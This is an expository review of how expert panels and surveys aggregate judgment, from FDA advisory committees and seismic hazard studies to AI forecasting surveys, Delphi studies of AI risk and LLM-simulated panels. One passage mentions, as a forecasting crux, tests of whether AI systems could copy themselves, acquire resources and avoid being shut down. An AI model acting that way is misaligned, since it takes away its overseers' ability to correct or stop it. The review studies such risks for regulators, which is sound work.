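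Other studies have found both more and less agreement. The same review of grant research cites a study with a reliability of 0.80. The study of the EU programme also found that three experts' separate assessments agreed very closely with each other and with the scores after the experts met. But no second group discussed the same proposals, so the study could not compare panels. Pier and colleagues (2018) found no agreement among 43 reviewers of 25 US applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, which made them hard to tell apart. When nearly every proposal is good, reviewers may give similar scores but rank the proposals differently, so the result depends on whether a study measures agreement on scores or on rankings.

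Percentages of agreement can also make panels look more reliable than they are. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* cites a comparison in which a simplified procedure, with smaller panels and shorter proposals, agreed with the standard one about 75 per cent of the time. If a funder accepts one proposal in five, two panels choosing at random would agree on 68 per cent of decisions, because both would reject most proposals. Chance agreement would be higher for AI panels looking for rare dangers. Two panels that each flagged one model in 20 at random would agree about 90 per cent of the time.

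Choosing different reviewers may do little to improve agreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors it examined, including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, had only small effects on agreement. Adding reviewers is a more dependable remedy, up to a point. The Swiss study of remote evaluation cites one analysis that found five reviewers to be the best number given the cost, and another that found reliability was greatest with about ten panel members.

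Funding panels judge how promising and worthwhile research is, which is partly a matter of values. Two expert panels on AI should find it easier to agree on how often a model completes a specified task. They would be more like funding panels if they had to decide whether the model's results amounted to a "substantial" contribution. A regulator could test this by giving two panels the same file, collecting members' private estimates before each meeting, and comparing the differences within and between panels before and after discussion.

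### The FDA's change of voting procedure

The FDA decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices in the United States. In difficult cases it consults an advisory committee of outside experts, which usually meets for a day to question the company, discuss the evidence and vote on the FDA's questions. Members used to vote aloud in turn, giving their reasons as they voted. Since 1 August 2007 they have voted at the same time, nearly always by pressing buttons, and have explained their votes only after the count. The FDA made this change to prevent later voters from following earlier ones, as in the cascades described above.

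*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines 563 meetings and 1,091 votes from 1999 to 2016. The table compares the two periods. The drug outcomes cover only new drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious safety warning on a drug's label.

| | Voting in turn | Voting at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | about 45% | about 26% |
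| New drugs that committees recommended | 78 of 116 (67%) | 155 of 215 (72%) |
| Drugs later withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (9%) | 5 of 145 (3%) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later received one | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |
| Drugs approved with a boxed warning that later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |

After adjustment for differences in the products, questions and committee members, the estimated fall in unanimity was smaller, from 45 to 32 per cent. The fall still matters because the FDA followed 97 per cent of unanimous recommendations but only 82 per cent of those backed by a majority. This may be because unanimous cases are clearer, but false unanimity could also give a weak recommendation more influence than it deserves.

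Urfalino and Costa (2015) had already reported the fall in unanimity, which researchers took as evidence of herding. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, tried to measure the herding directly. Their model distinguishes committee members who rely only on their own reading of the evidence from those who also consider the votes already cast. By comparing votes cast in turn with votes cast simultaneously, they estimated that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that about 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn were herd votes. The second figure is much lower because a member who is willing to follow others does so only when the earlier votes contradict their own view strongly enough.

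On a committee of ten, 9 per cent is nearly one vote per question. Since one dissenter prevents unanimity, even a fairly low rate of herding could make many divided committees look unanimous. Temporary members were more likely to herd than regular ones.

Newham and Midjord could not observe anyone's private assessment, so their estimate depends on the model. If the new procedure also changed what members learned before they voted, the estimate might wrongly attribute some of the effect of that change to an end to herding. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* argues that the procedure did change what members learned. A member who votes late in a sequence can learn from colleagues' votes and reasons without asking for them, but when everyone votes at once, members have to find out during the discussion what their colleagues know.

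The transcripts partly support this. After the change, members directed 9.9 per cent of questions to other named members, up from 8.0 per cent, and shared speaking time more equally. The researchers used software that represents words as points, with similar meanings close together, to measure the range of topics in each meeting. That range widened after 2007 and was associated with fewer unanimous votes. Broader discussion accounted for just over half of the adjusted fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

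This result weakens the simple account of herding but does not refute it, since broader discussion explains just over half of the fall on the best estimate. A wider range of words is also an indirect sign that members exchanged more evidence, and the range widened by an average of only about 3 per cent on each dimension of meaning. The researchers adjusted for many differences between cases, but could not rule out that a complicated drug caused both a wide-ranging discussion and a divided vote.

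It is also hard to know whether the committees became more accurate. They all changed procedure at the same time, so there was no control group, and the FDA was restricting conflicts of interest in the same years. The main results held when the researchers looked only at the three years before and after the change, and when they compared meetings with the same chair. Drugs approved later had spent less time on the market, so problems had less time to appear. After the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically clear.

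Even that fall might have happened because more drugs carried a boxed warning from the start. The figures in the table imply that the FDA gave one at approval to 39 per cent of the drugs it approved before the change (27 of 70) and 53 per cent of those it approved afterwards (77 of 145). With more of the risky drugs already carrying a warning, fewer could get their first one later. Better advice from the committees might have led to these earlier warnings, but the FDA might also have become more willing to give them. The comparison also misses good drugs that committees wrongly rejected, because those drugs rarely reach the market.

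Simultaneous voting does not remove every effect of order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* studied split votes on a panel for heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005, some taken in turn and others simultaneously. Under both procedures, members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, whereas simple herding should have put them in the majority. However, the study excluded unanimous votes, where successful herding would appear. Early speakers may shape the majority's view before later ones can raise objections. If so, an AI panel should vary its speaking order as well as hide its members' votes.

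Discussion is still worthwhile. *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, which also uses FDA transcripts, finds that deliberation significantly increases accuracy, while changes to the rules or membership do not always help. An AI panel could easily adopt the FDA's procedure by discussing the evidence, entering probabilities simultaneously, and then explaining them. Members would need to know the procedure in advance, because it can encourage better questions only if they expect to vote without seeing one another's answers.

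An agency also has to keep using the body that the rule covers. In *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, Craven (2026) reports that the FDA increasingly takes advice from expert panels outside its advisory committees. Researchers C. Joseph Ross Daval and Aaron Kesselheim argue that this may violate the US law on advisory committees. They point out that advisory committees have continuing members who discuss and vote on the agency's questions.

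### Two estimates of earthquake hazard

Engineers designing a nuclear plant need to know how often the ground beneath it will shake harder than a given amount. East of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are too rare to determine this from the record, and specialists interpret the limited evidence differently. Two large studies in the 1980s therefore relied on expert judgment.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covered all 69 sites with operating plants in the region. It questioned its experts individually, and its staff combined the answers. The Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, covered most of the same sites. It grouped earth scientists into teams and questioned each team about where earthquakes might start and how often. Its analysts used a weighted combination of models to estimate the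 strength of the shaking at a distance.

*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, but their medians differed much less. A single extreme answer can cause this, because it can raise a mean many times over without moving the median. The committee's sponsors warned that rigid equal weighting could let one outlying input determine the final estimate.

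The difference between the studies affected policy, and several attempts to explain it had not fully succeeded. In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its seven members concluded in their 1997 report that differences between such studies came from procedure rather than technical matters. They recognised that the two studies had used different inputs, but chose not to investigate where either had gone wrong. Their conclusion is therefore an informed judgment from reviewing many studies, and nobody had tested it by changing the procedure while keeping the experts and data the same.

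The two studies also cannot show whether individuals or teams give better answers, because they also differed in their sponsors and their methods for estimating ground shaking. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, individual experts' assessments also differed significantly within each study. No one could check either set of answers, because shaking of this kind may not occur at a site for thousands of years.

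The committee's most useful idea was to separate roles that experts had often combined. A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis. A resource expert knows a particular dataset or method well, such as a geologist who has mapped the faults near a site. An evaluator questions both and judges how credible each hypothesis is. An integrator combines the judgments and takes responsibility for the result. One person can fill different roles at different times, but everyone should know which role that person has at each stage.

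In a dispute over AI, an engineer who believes that a model has accelerated research would be a proponent when presenting that case. An employee who knows how the company recorded its test results would be a resource expert. Neither would have to pretend to be neutral, because the evaluators would make the judgment. The evaluators would have to consider hypotheses they rejected, and the facilitator would have to deal with any evaluator who kept arguing for a favored hypothesis.

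Budnitz and colleagues also matched the effort to the difficulty of the question. They defined four levels of study.

| Level | Who makes the judgment | How they use other experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One integrator, who may be a person or a team | Reads published work and draws on experience |
| 2 | One integrator | Also contacts people who hold competing views or know the site |
| 3 | One integrator | Also brings those people together to debate |
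| 4 | A panel of evaluators, led by a facilitator who also integrates their judgments | Evaluators question proponents in workshops and give formal judgments |

The choice of level depends on how much an issue affects the result and how complex and disputed it is, as well as on budgets, regulation and public concern. Different parts of one study can have different levels. In the committee's example, engineers assessing a large bridge in Illinois hold a debate about prehistoric earthquakes, which are important and disputed, and rely on published work for everything else. A regulator could similarly leave routine test scores to one analyst and convene a panel only to decide how much of a company's speed-up was due to AI.

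At level 4, each evaluator gives their own assessment of the hypotheses, including its uncertainty. They also estimate the range of views that the wider technical community would hold if all its members had seen the same evidence and taken part in the same discussions. For example, an evaluator might put the chance that a model had crossed a threshold at 80 per cent, but expect informed colleagues' estimates to range from 20 to 90 per cent. The evaluator would report both, and the facilitator would combine the panel's answers to estimate the community's views.

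The facilitator has considerable power over that result. Some experts in earlier studies had complained that the way their answers were combined was a "black box". The committee therefore wanted facilitators to explain their result to the panel, obtain as much agreement with it as possible, and defend it to outsiders. It hoped thorough discussion would usually make equal weights reasonable, but the facilitator could use unequal weights if equal ones would clearly misrepresent the community. The committee did not require the experts to agree on one interpretation, and expected they often would not.

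Outside reviewers provide another check. They can read a nearly finished report, or follow the work from the beginning and correct problems as they appear. The committee strongly recommended the second approach for complex issues, especially for reviewing the procedure, though it recognised that reviewers involved throughout lose some independence. Embedded evaluators at AI companies face a similar trade-off.

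When the report appeared, nobody had fully carried out the level 4 procedure it recommended. The National Academies reviewed the guidance and thought its most important message was that the choice of experts and skilled facilitation could improve a study's quality. The US Geological Survey's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009) could draw on practical experience.

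The committee aimed for results that would remain stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. Stable results make regulation easier, but they can still be wrong, because a faithful summary of specialists' views includes any error they share. Five years of stability is also unrealistic for AI, where new models appear every few months. An AI panel could instead name the new test results that would make it reopen a finding.

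### Scientific advice in trade disputes

Governments that accuse one another of breaking WTO rules bring their cases before small panels, whose members are usually specialists in trade rather than science. When a dispute depends on a scientific question, the panel can request a written report from an expert review group or consult experts individually. A review group shows its draft to the disputing governments, considers their comments and gives the panel a final report, which is only advisory. Citizens of the countries in the dispute cannot normally join the group unless both sides agree.

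In the 1990s, a panel judged the European Communities' ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. It chose individual experts instead of a review group because it wanted a range of opinions on each scientific question and expected a group to produce a single consensus view. Later panels have generally followed its example. They send written questions to each expert, let the governments comment on the replies, and then question the experts at a joint hearing. The experts therefore hear one another's reasons, as in a mixed design, but they do not then give the panel a second set of private estimates to combine.

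When the experts disagree, the panel does not count votes, and it can often answer the legal question without deciding which expert is right. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panel rulings, held in the same dispute that a government may rely in good faith on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. But the view has to address the risk in question. One expert, George Lucier, estimated that hormone-treated meat would cause about one case of breast cancer among every million women. The Appellate Body found his estimate insufficient to justify the ban because it did not come from research on hormone residues in meat and conflicted with studies that did examine them.

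This approach suits a regulator who must decide whether a company's safety claim is defensible. It works less well when the regulator needs a number, because whoever sets the safeguards must still combine the experts' figures or decide which risk to guard against.

The European Communities later carried out a new risk assessment, renewed its ban, and argued that the United States and Canada should end the trade sanctions they had imposed over the original ban. A second panel consulted scientists including Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, who had both taken part in evaluations of the hormones by a joint expert committee of the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. The new European assessment had questioned the validity of those evaluations and explicitly declined to follow them.

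The Appellate Body ruled in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008) that consulting the two scientists was improper because their role required them to judge criticism of their own work. It also held that a panel should not ask its experts whether they would have reached the same conclusions as the government's assessors. The panel's job was to check whether the government's assessment had coherent reasoning and respectable scientific support.

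The ruling did not resolve the practical dispute. The WTO (2008) reported that the European Communities welcomed it even though the sanctions continued, because they understood it to mean that panels should not appoint scientists whose independence and impartiality were likely to be compromised. The United States submitted a written statement of its concerns about the report. The scientists who know most about a disputed evaluation are often the ones who carried it out, so a strict independence rule can deprive a panel of useful knowledge.

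Financial interests are therefore not the only threat to independence. According to *Independence of Experts and Standards for Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (2017), an expert's institutional affiliation can also cast doubt on their impartiality under WTO rules of conduct. Pauwelyn (2009) cites the selection of experts in the second hormones dispute as an example of WTO practice developing informally, outside the treaties, which raises questions about participation and fairness. A regulator convening AI experts could avoid some of these questions by publishing its conflict-of-interest rules before choosing anyone.

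A regulator could use the SSHAC roles to draw on conflicted experts' knowledge without letting them decide the outcome. If a company challenges an evaluator's report on its model, the people who wrote the report can explain their tests and answer questions as proponents or resource experts, but other people should judge the challenge. Because the field is small, the regulator may have to find some of those other people in neighbouring specialties.

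Australian courts developed concurrent evidence, a way of examining opposing experts together that judges in England and Wales can also use. The experts usually write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. They then answer the judge's questions side by side and may question each other. Because the judge decides the case, the experts can explain exactly where they differ without having to compromise.

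## Surveys and structured elicitation of AI experts

Researchers have polled AI experts one by one, let them revise their answers after reading one another's reasons, and paid them to debate for months. The researchers asked how fast models will improve, how much models speed up work, and how likely models are to cause a catastrophe, which are close to the questions a regulator would ask. Few of these questions have known answers yet, and most of those that do are about test scores.

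### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, surveys a fixed group of people about AI each month. FRI wanted to map what experts and the public believe about AI's future and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel, known as LEAP, is a form of separate consultation. The panel's second survey, in summer 2025, included 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes (FRI, *Wave 2*, 2025). It also included 58 superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on short-run forecasts, and 1,022 members of the public.

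Polling the same people repeatedly helps explain why their average answer has changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two one-off surveys of AI researchers. The median year given for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The researchers may have learned from recent progress. They may also have been following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, since 2047 was 24 years away in 2023. If the two surveys reached different people, that could also explain some of the change.

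FRI repeated one of its questions after nine months and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question used a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists gave a probability for each level that AI might have reached by 2040. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15 per cent rose and 11 per cent fell by more than a point. Surveying different people each time could have found the same small rise in the averages, but could not have shown that individuals had moved in both directions.

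Some LEAP questions ask panelists to predict what the panel itself will say. One asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of how AI had developed. The average expert answered 23 per cent, and FRI at first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 25 per cent if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed out the error, FRI corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

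A regulator might still want such questions, because a later vote of the panel can settle them even if nobody agrees on how to measure "rapid". FRI asked a similar question about AGI in the spring of 2026, but asked for a probability. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These forecasts predict a future majority opinion, which could be wrong.

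### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. It also asked how much faster AI made them, and the median answer was 3 times.

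Speed can rise much more than value because people take on tasks that AI has made quick. In METR's example, an academic uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes a tenth of the working week and AI doesn't speed up the rest, the overall speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times. Without AI, the academic might never have thought the website worth building, so the value of the week's work may have risen only slightly.

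METR had reasons to doubt even the value figures. In its early 2025 experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. In the new survey, METR examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public results, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

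METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains and corrected their answers towards the truth. It also suggests that they may have corrected too far, that their work may differ from other people's, or that they may be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most.

A simple average hides this problem. Suppose that 95 of 100 respondents report a twofold gain and the other five, all evaluators, report a 1.2-fold gain. The mean is 1.96 and the median is 2. If the evaluators are right about everyone's work, both figures are far too high, and polling more people like the 95 would not correct them. If the evaluators do a different kind of work, all 100 may be right about themselves, and the average depends on how many people of each kind answered. Weighting the two groups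 equally would give 1.6, which is wrong under both explanations.

The same problem affects LEAP, which asked participants when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80 per cent success. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The public made up three quarters of participants in the second survey, so a single figure for such a panel would mostly reflect public opinion. FRI avoids this by reporting the groups separately. It is harder to decide how to combine answers within the expert group, where more than a third of the members came from policy institutes. A convener should decide which kinds of expert to count, and how to weight them, before seeing their answers.

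Survey results also depend on who replies. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, while the rate was far higher among its own staff and their contacts. People with unusual views or habits may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire. METR suggests that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains instead of relying on the employees' own estimates. Managers and researchers would see more of the work, although managers may share their company's optimism about AI.

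### Debates between specialists and superforecasters

Polls like these record disagreement but don't test whether it would persist after experts discussed their reasons. FRI tried to test this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament used a mixed design with 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, who forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes in four stages.

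1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Specialists worked in teams with other specialists, and superforecasters with other superforecasters.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams.
4. The mixed teams read other teams' reasoning and made their final forecasts.

The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave participants an incentive to share what they knew, an incentive that members of ordinary committees often lack.

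*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports large disagreements between AI specialists and superforecasters, with minimal movement in their forecasts. By the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

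This is odd if people respond only to evidence, since both sides had access to the same arguments by the end. But nothing that happened during the tournament could have shown either side to be wrong about extinction by 2100, so participants could keep looking for support for their first view without penalty. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned of this weakness in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* before the tournament began, noting that results arrive slowly and that it is hard to find short-run questions that indicate long-run outcomes.

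FRI then tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In spring 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent about eight weeks reading, debating and explaining each other's positions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

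The debate did clarify what the two groups disagreed about. Each side could describe the other's case, so misunderstanding did not seem to be the main cause. The sceptics expected AI to gain power over the physical world slowly and people to respond to problems as they appeared, and they thought anyone predicting a catastrophe carried a heavy burden of proof. The worried group thought it obviously dangerous to build systems more capable than people. Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the organisers asked about very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

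The groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even resolving this question was expected to close only a small part of the gap between the groups. Still, a list of cruxes shows a regulator which tests to fund next, which an average of the groups' forecasts of 20 and 0.12 per cent does not.

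Later polling suggests that the two kinds of expert now disagree less about AI's general importance. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical distributions for AI's effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters had moved further since 2025. Four years of visible progress may have narrowed a disagreement that remained after four months of argument. But most of the panelists were different people, and the question was about the size of AI's impact, which is little guide to the chance of a disaster.

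### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used Delphi with a much larger group. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's reasons as well as the distribution of answers. The researchers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged without reconsidering it.

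For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

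With business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was at least 5 per cent for all 24 and still above 10 per cent for five. The table shows four of the most severe risks.

| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
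| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The intervals in the table describe how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. During pilot testing, they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. After this change, a $50 billion loss fell between two levels of the scale.

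The 18 risks also overlap, so their probabilities cannot be combined as if the risks were independent. If they were, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the same event would count under every heading, the chance could be as low as 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability.

The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, so comparisons between risks are partly comparisons between groups of people. The groups ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who choose to study a risk may be unusually worried about it. Every expert could also choose three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth there but only 20th in the specialists' severity ratings. The researchers suggest that risks outside people's own field may stand out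 more to them, or that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about.

Selection may have raised the survey's figures generally. The researchers could track two of their four recruitment channels. They invited 826 experts through those two, and 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered. Tournaments have produced much lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but one of them counted only events with more than 800 million deaths. Different definitions of catastrophe explain some of the gap, and nobody yet knows how much of the rest is error.

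The study is more informative about the kinds of disagreement that remained. Experts disagreed about who was exposed to a risk, which better evidence could in principle settle, and about who was responsible for dealing with it, which depends largely on values. Most expected substantial harm but differed sharply over the chance of the worst outcomes. Some disagreement was about wording. One expert asked whether the harm from an AI tool that performs badly for some patients should be measured from zero or against the method it replaces. A joint panel could have quickly agreed on an answer and then asked everyone to estimate the same thing.

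Saeri and colleagues propose adversarial collaboration for disagreements that Delphi could not resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's experience suggests that this would explain those disagreements better but produce little agreement.

### Expert estimates in risk models

Experts asked for the probability of a whole catastrophe must judge many things at once. Murray and colleagues instead divide a risk into parts. In their models of cyberattacks, experts use the IDEA protocol to estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

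For example, suppose that 100 criminal groups each make three attempts a year, that 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $5 million in damage. The expected damage is $30 million a year. If access to an AI model doubled the success rate, the expected damage would rise to $60 million. Because every input is uncertain, the researchers draw random values from the experts' ranges thousands of times and calculate the damage each time, which gives a distribution of possible totals.

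The risk model then needs a link to test results. In an earlier study, Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware using an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The chance without AI was assumed to be 25 per cent. An organisation can use these answers to turn a new AI model's test score into a risk estimate without reconvening the experts, as long as the relationship between scores and real attacks has not changed.

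This approach makes disagreements easier to locate. Two experts whose estimates of annual damage differ tenfold may agree on everything except the number of attackers. The approach also lets people estimate only the parts they know about, so a software expert doesn't have to guess about criminals.

However, dividing a risk into parts can magnify shared errors. If an attack has five steps and the experts overstate the chance of success at each by 20 per cent, the overall chance will be about 2.5 times too high (1.2⁵). Errors in different directions would partly cancel out. Random draws from the experts' own ranges do not reveal the problem, because those ranges contain the same errors. Adding more experts with the same assumptions would not help either, as the correlated-error formula shows.

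Some of the inputs can eventually be checked. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change, the modellers will have to review it. But few recorded harms can yet be linked directly to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, lists getting well-calibrated inputs from specialists among the unsolved problems. It also notes that the European Union's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, although there is no consensus on what that is.

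### Accuracy where the answers are known

By September 2025, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts from 2022. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

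| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Averaging the two groups' forecasts could not have corrected this, because both were wrong in the same direction. On the Olympiad question, the specialists' forecast of 8.6 per cent has a Brier score of 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent has a score of 0.95. The mean forecast, about 5.5 per cent, scores 0.89, which is worse than the specialists alone. Someone who knew nothing about the subject and said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

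Across all 38 questions, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, so pooling removed a good deal of individual error. But the median did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of the existing trend. Many of the questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events, which favours extrapolation. A convener could still publish the trend beside the experts' median and ask the experts to justify any difference.

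More recent LEAP forecasts show a similar pattern. In late 2025, FRI asked experts to forecast the best score any model would achieve in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14 per cent, rising to 33 per cent only by the end of 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

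That miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the set contained only 15 problems. Each was worth almost seven percentage points, and the new score meant five correct answers. When FRI asked the question, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The problems also change over time, so later scores may not measure quite the same thing.

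In the spring of 2026, panelists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the medians predicted had therefore occurred with more than seven months of the year left.

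Raising every estimate about AI to correct for this would be a mistake, because benchmark scores are only one of the quantities being estimated. METR's respondents probably overestimated how much AI helped them. The 2022 forecasters were also too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The median specialist expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

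The resolved questions also do not show which side to believe about catastrophe. FRI grouped participants by their accuracy on short-run questions and found no significant relationship between accuracy and views on any long-term risk. Weighting participants by their performance on these questions would therefore have favoured neither the worried specialists nor the calmer superforecasters. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, which will test forecasts made eight years ahead but not those about the end of the century.

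### Panels simulated by language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) give a model several expert roles, such as different kinds of security specialist. These simulated experts then go through the Delphi rounds, and the model also acts as facilitator.

To test accuracy, they hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, gave five simulated experts the other agents' results, and asked for the missing figure. Across three benchmarks, the panel's average error with the two most capable models they used was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, and the correlation with the true values was 0.91 to 0.98. They also used simulated experts to repeat three studies of human experts, including Murray and colleagues' malware study, and report that the estimates agreed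 with those of the human panels on most quantities.

These results are weaker than they look. On one benchmark, much of the correlation arose because some kinds of task were easier than others. Within each kind of task, the correlation averaged 0.71, compared with at least 0.95 overall. The simulated experts' uncertainty estimates were also poor, with plausible ranges that contained the true value only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark. Filling in a missing score among similar ones is also much easier than estimating the chance of an attack that nobody has seen.

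A language model's agreement with human panels is evidence of accuracy only if someone has checked the human estimates. The model may be reproducing experts' published opinions, including their mistakes. Five roles played by one model are also likely to share more errors than five people with different training. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims that models forecast as well as superforecasters, because researchers often test the models on events that have already happened, and information about the results can leak into the test. Professional forecasters did better than the models in each of four quarterly comparisons on new questions from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of the gaps could have been due to chance.

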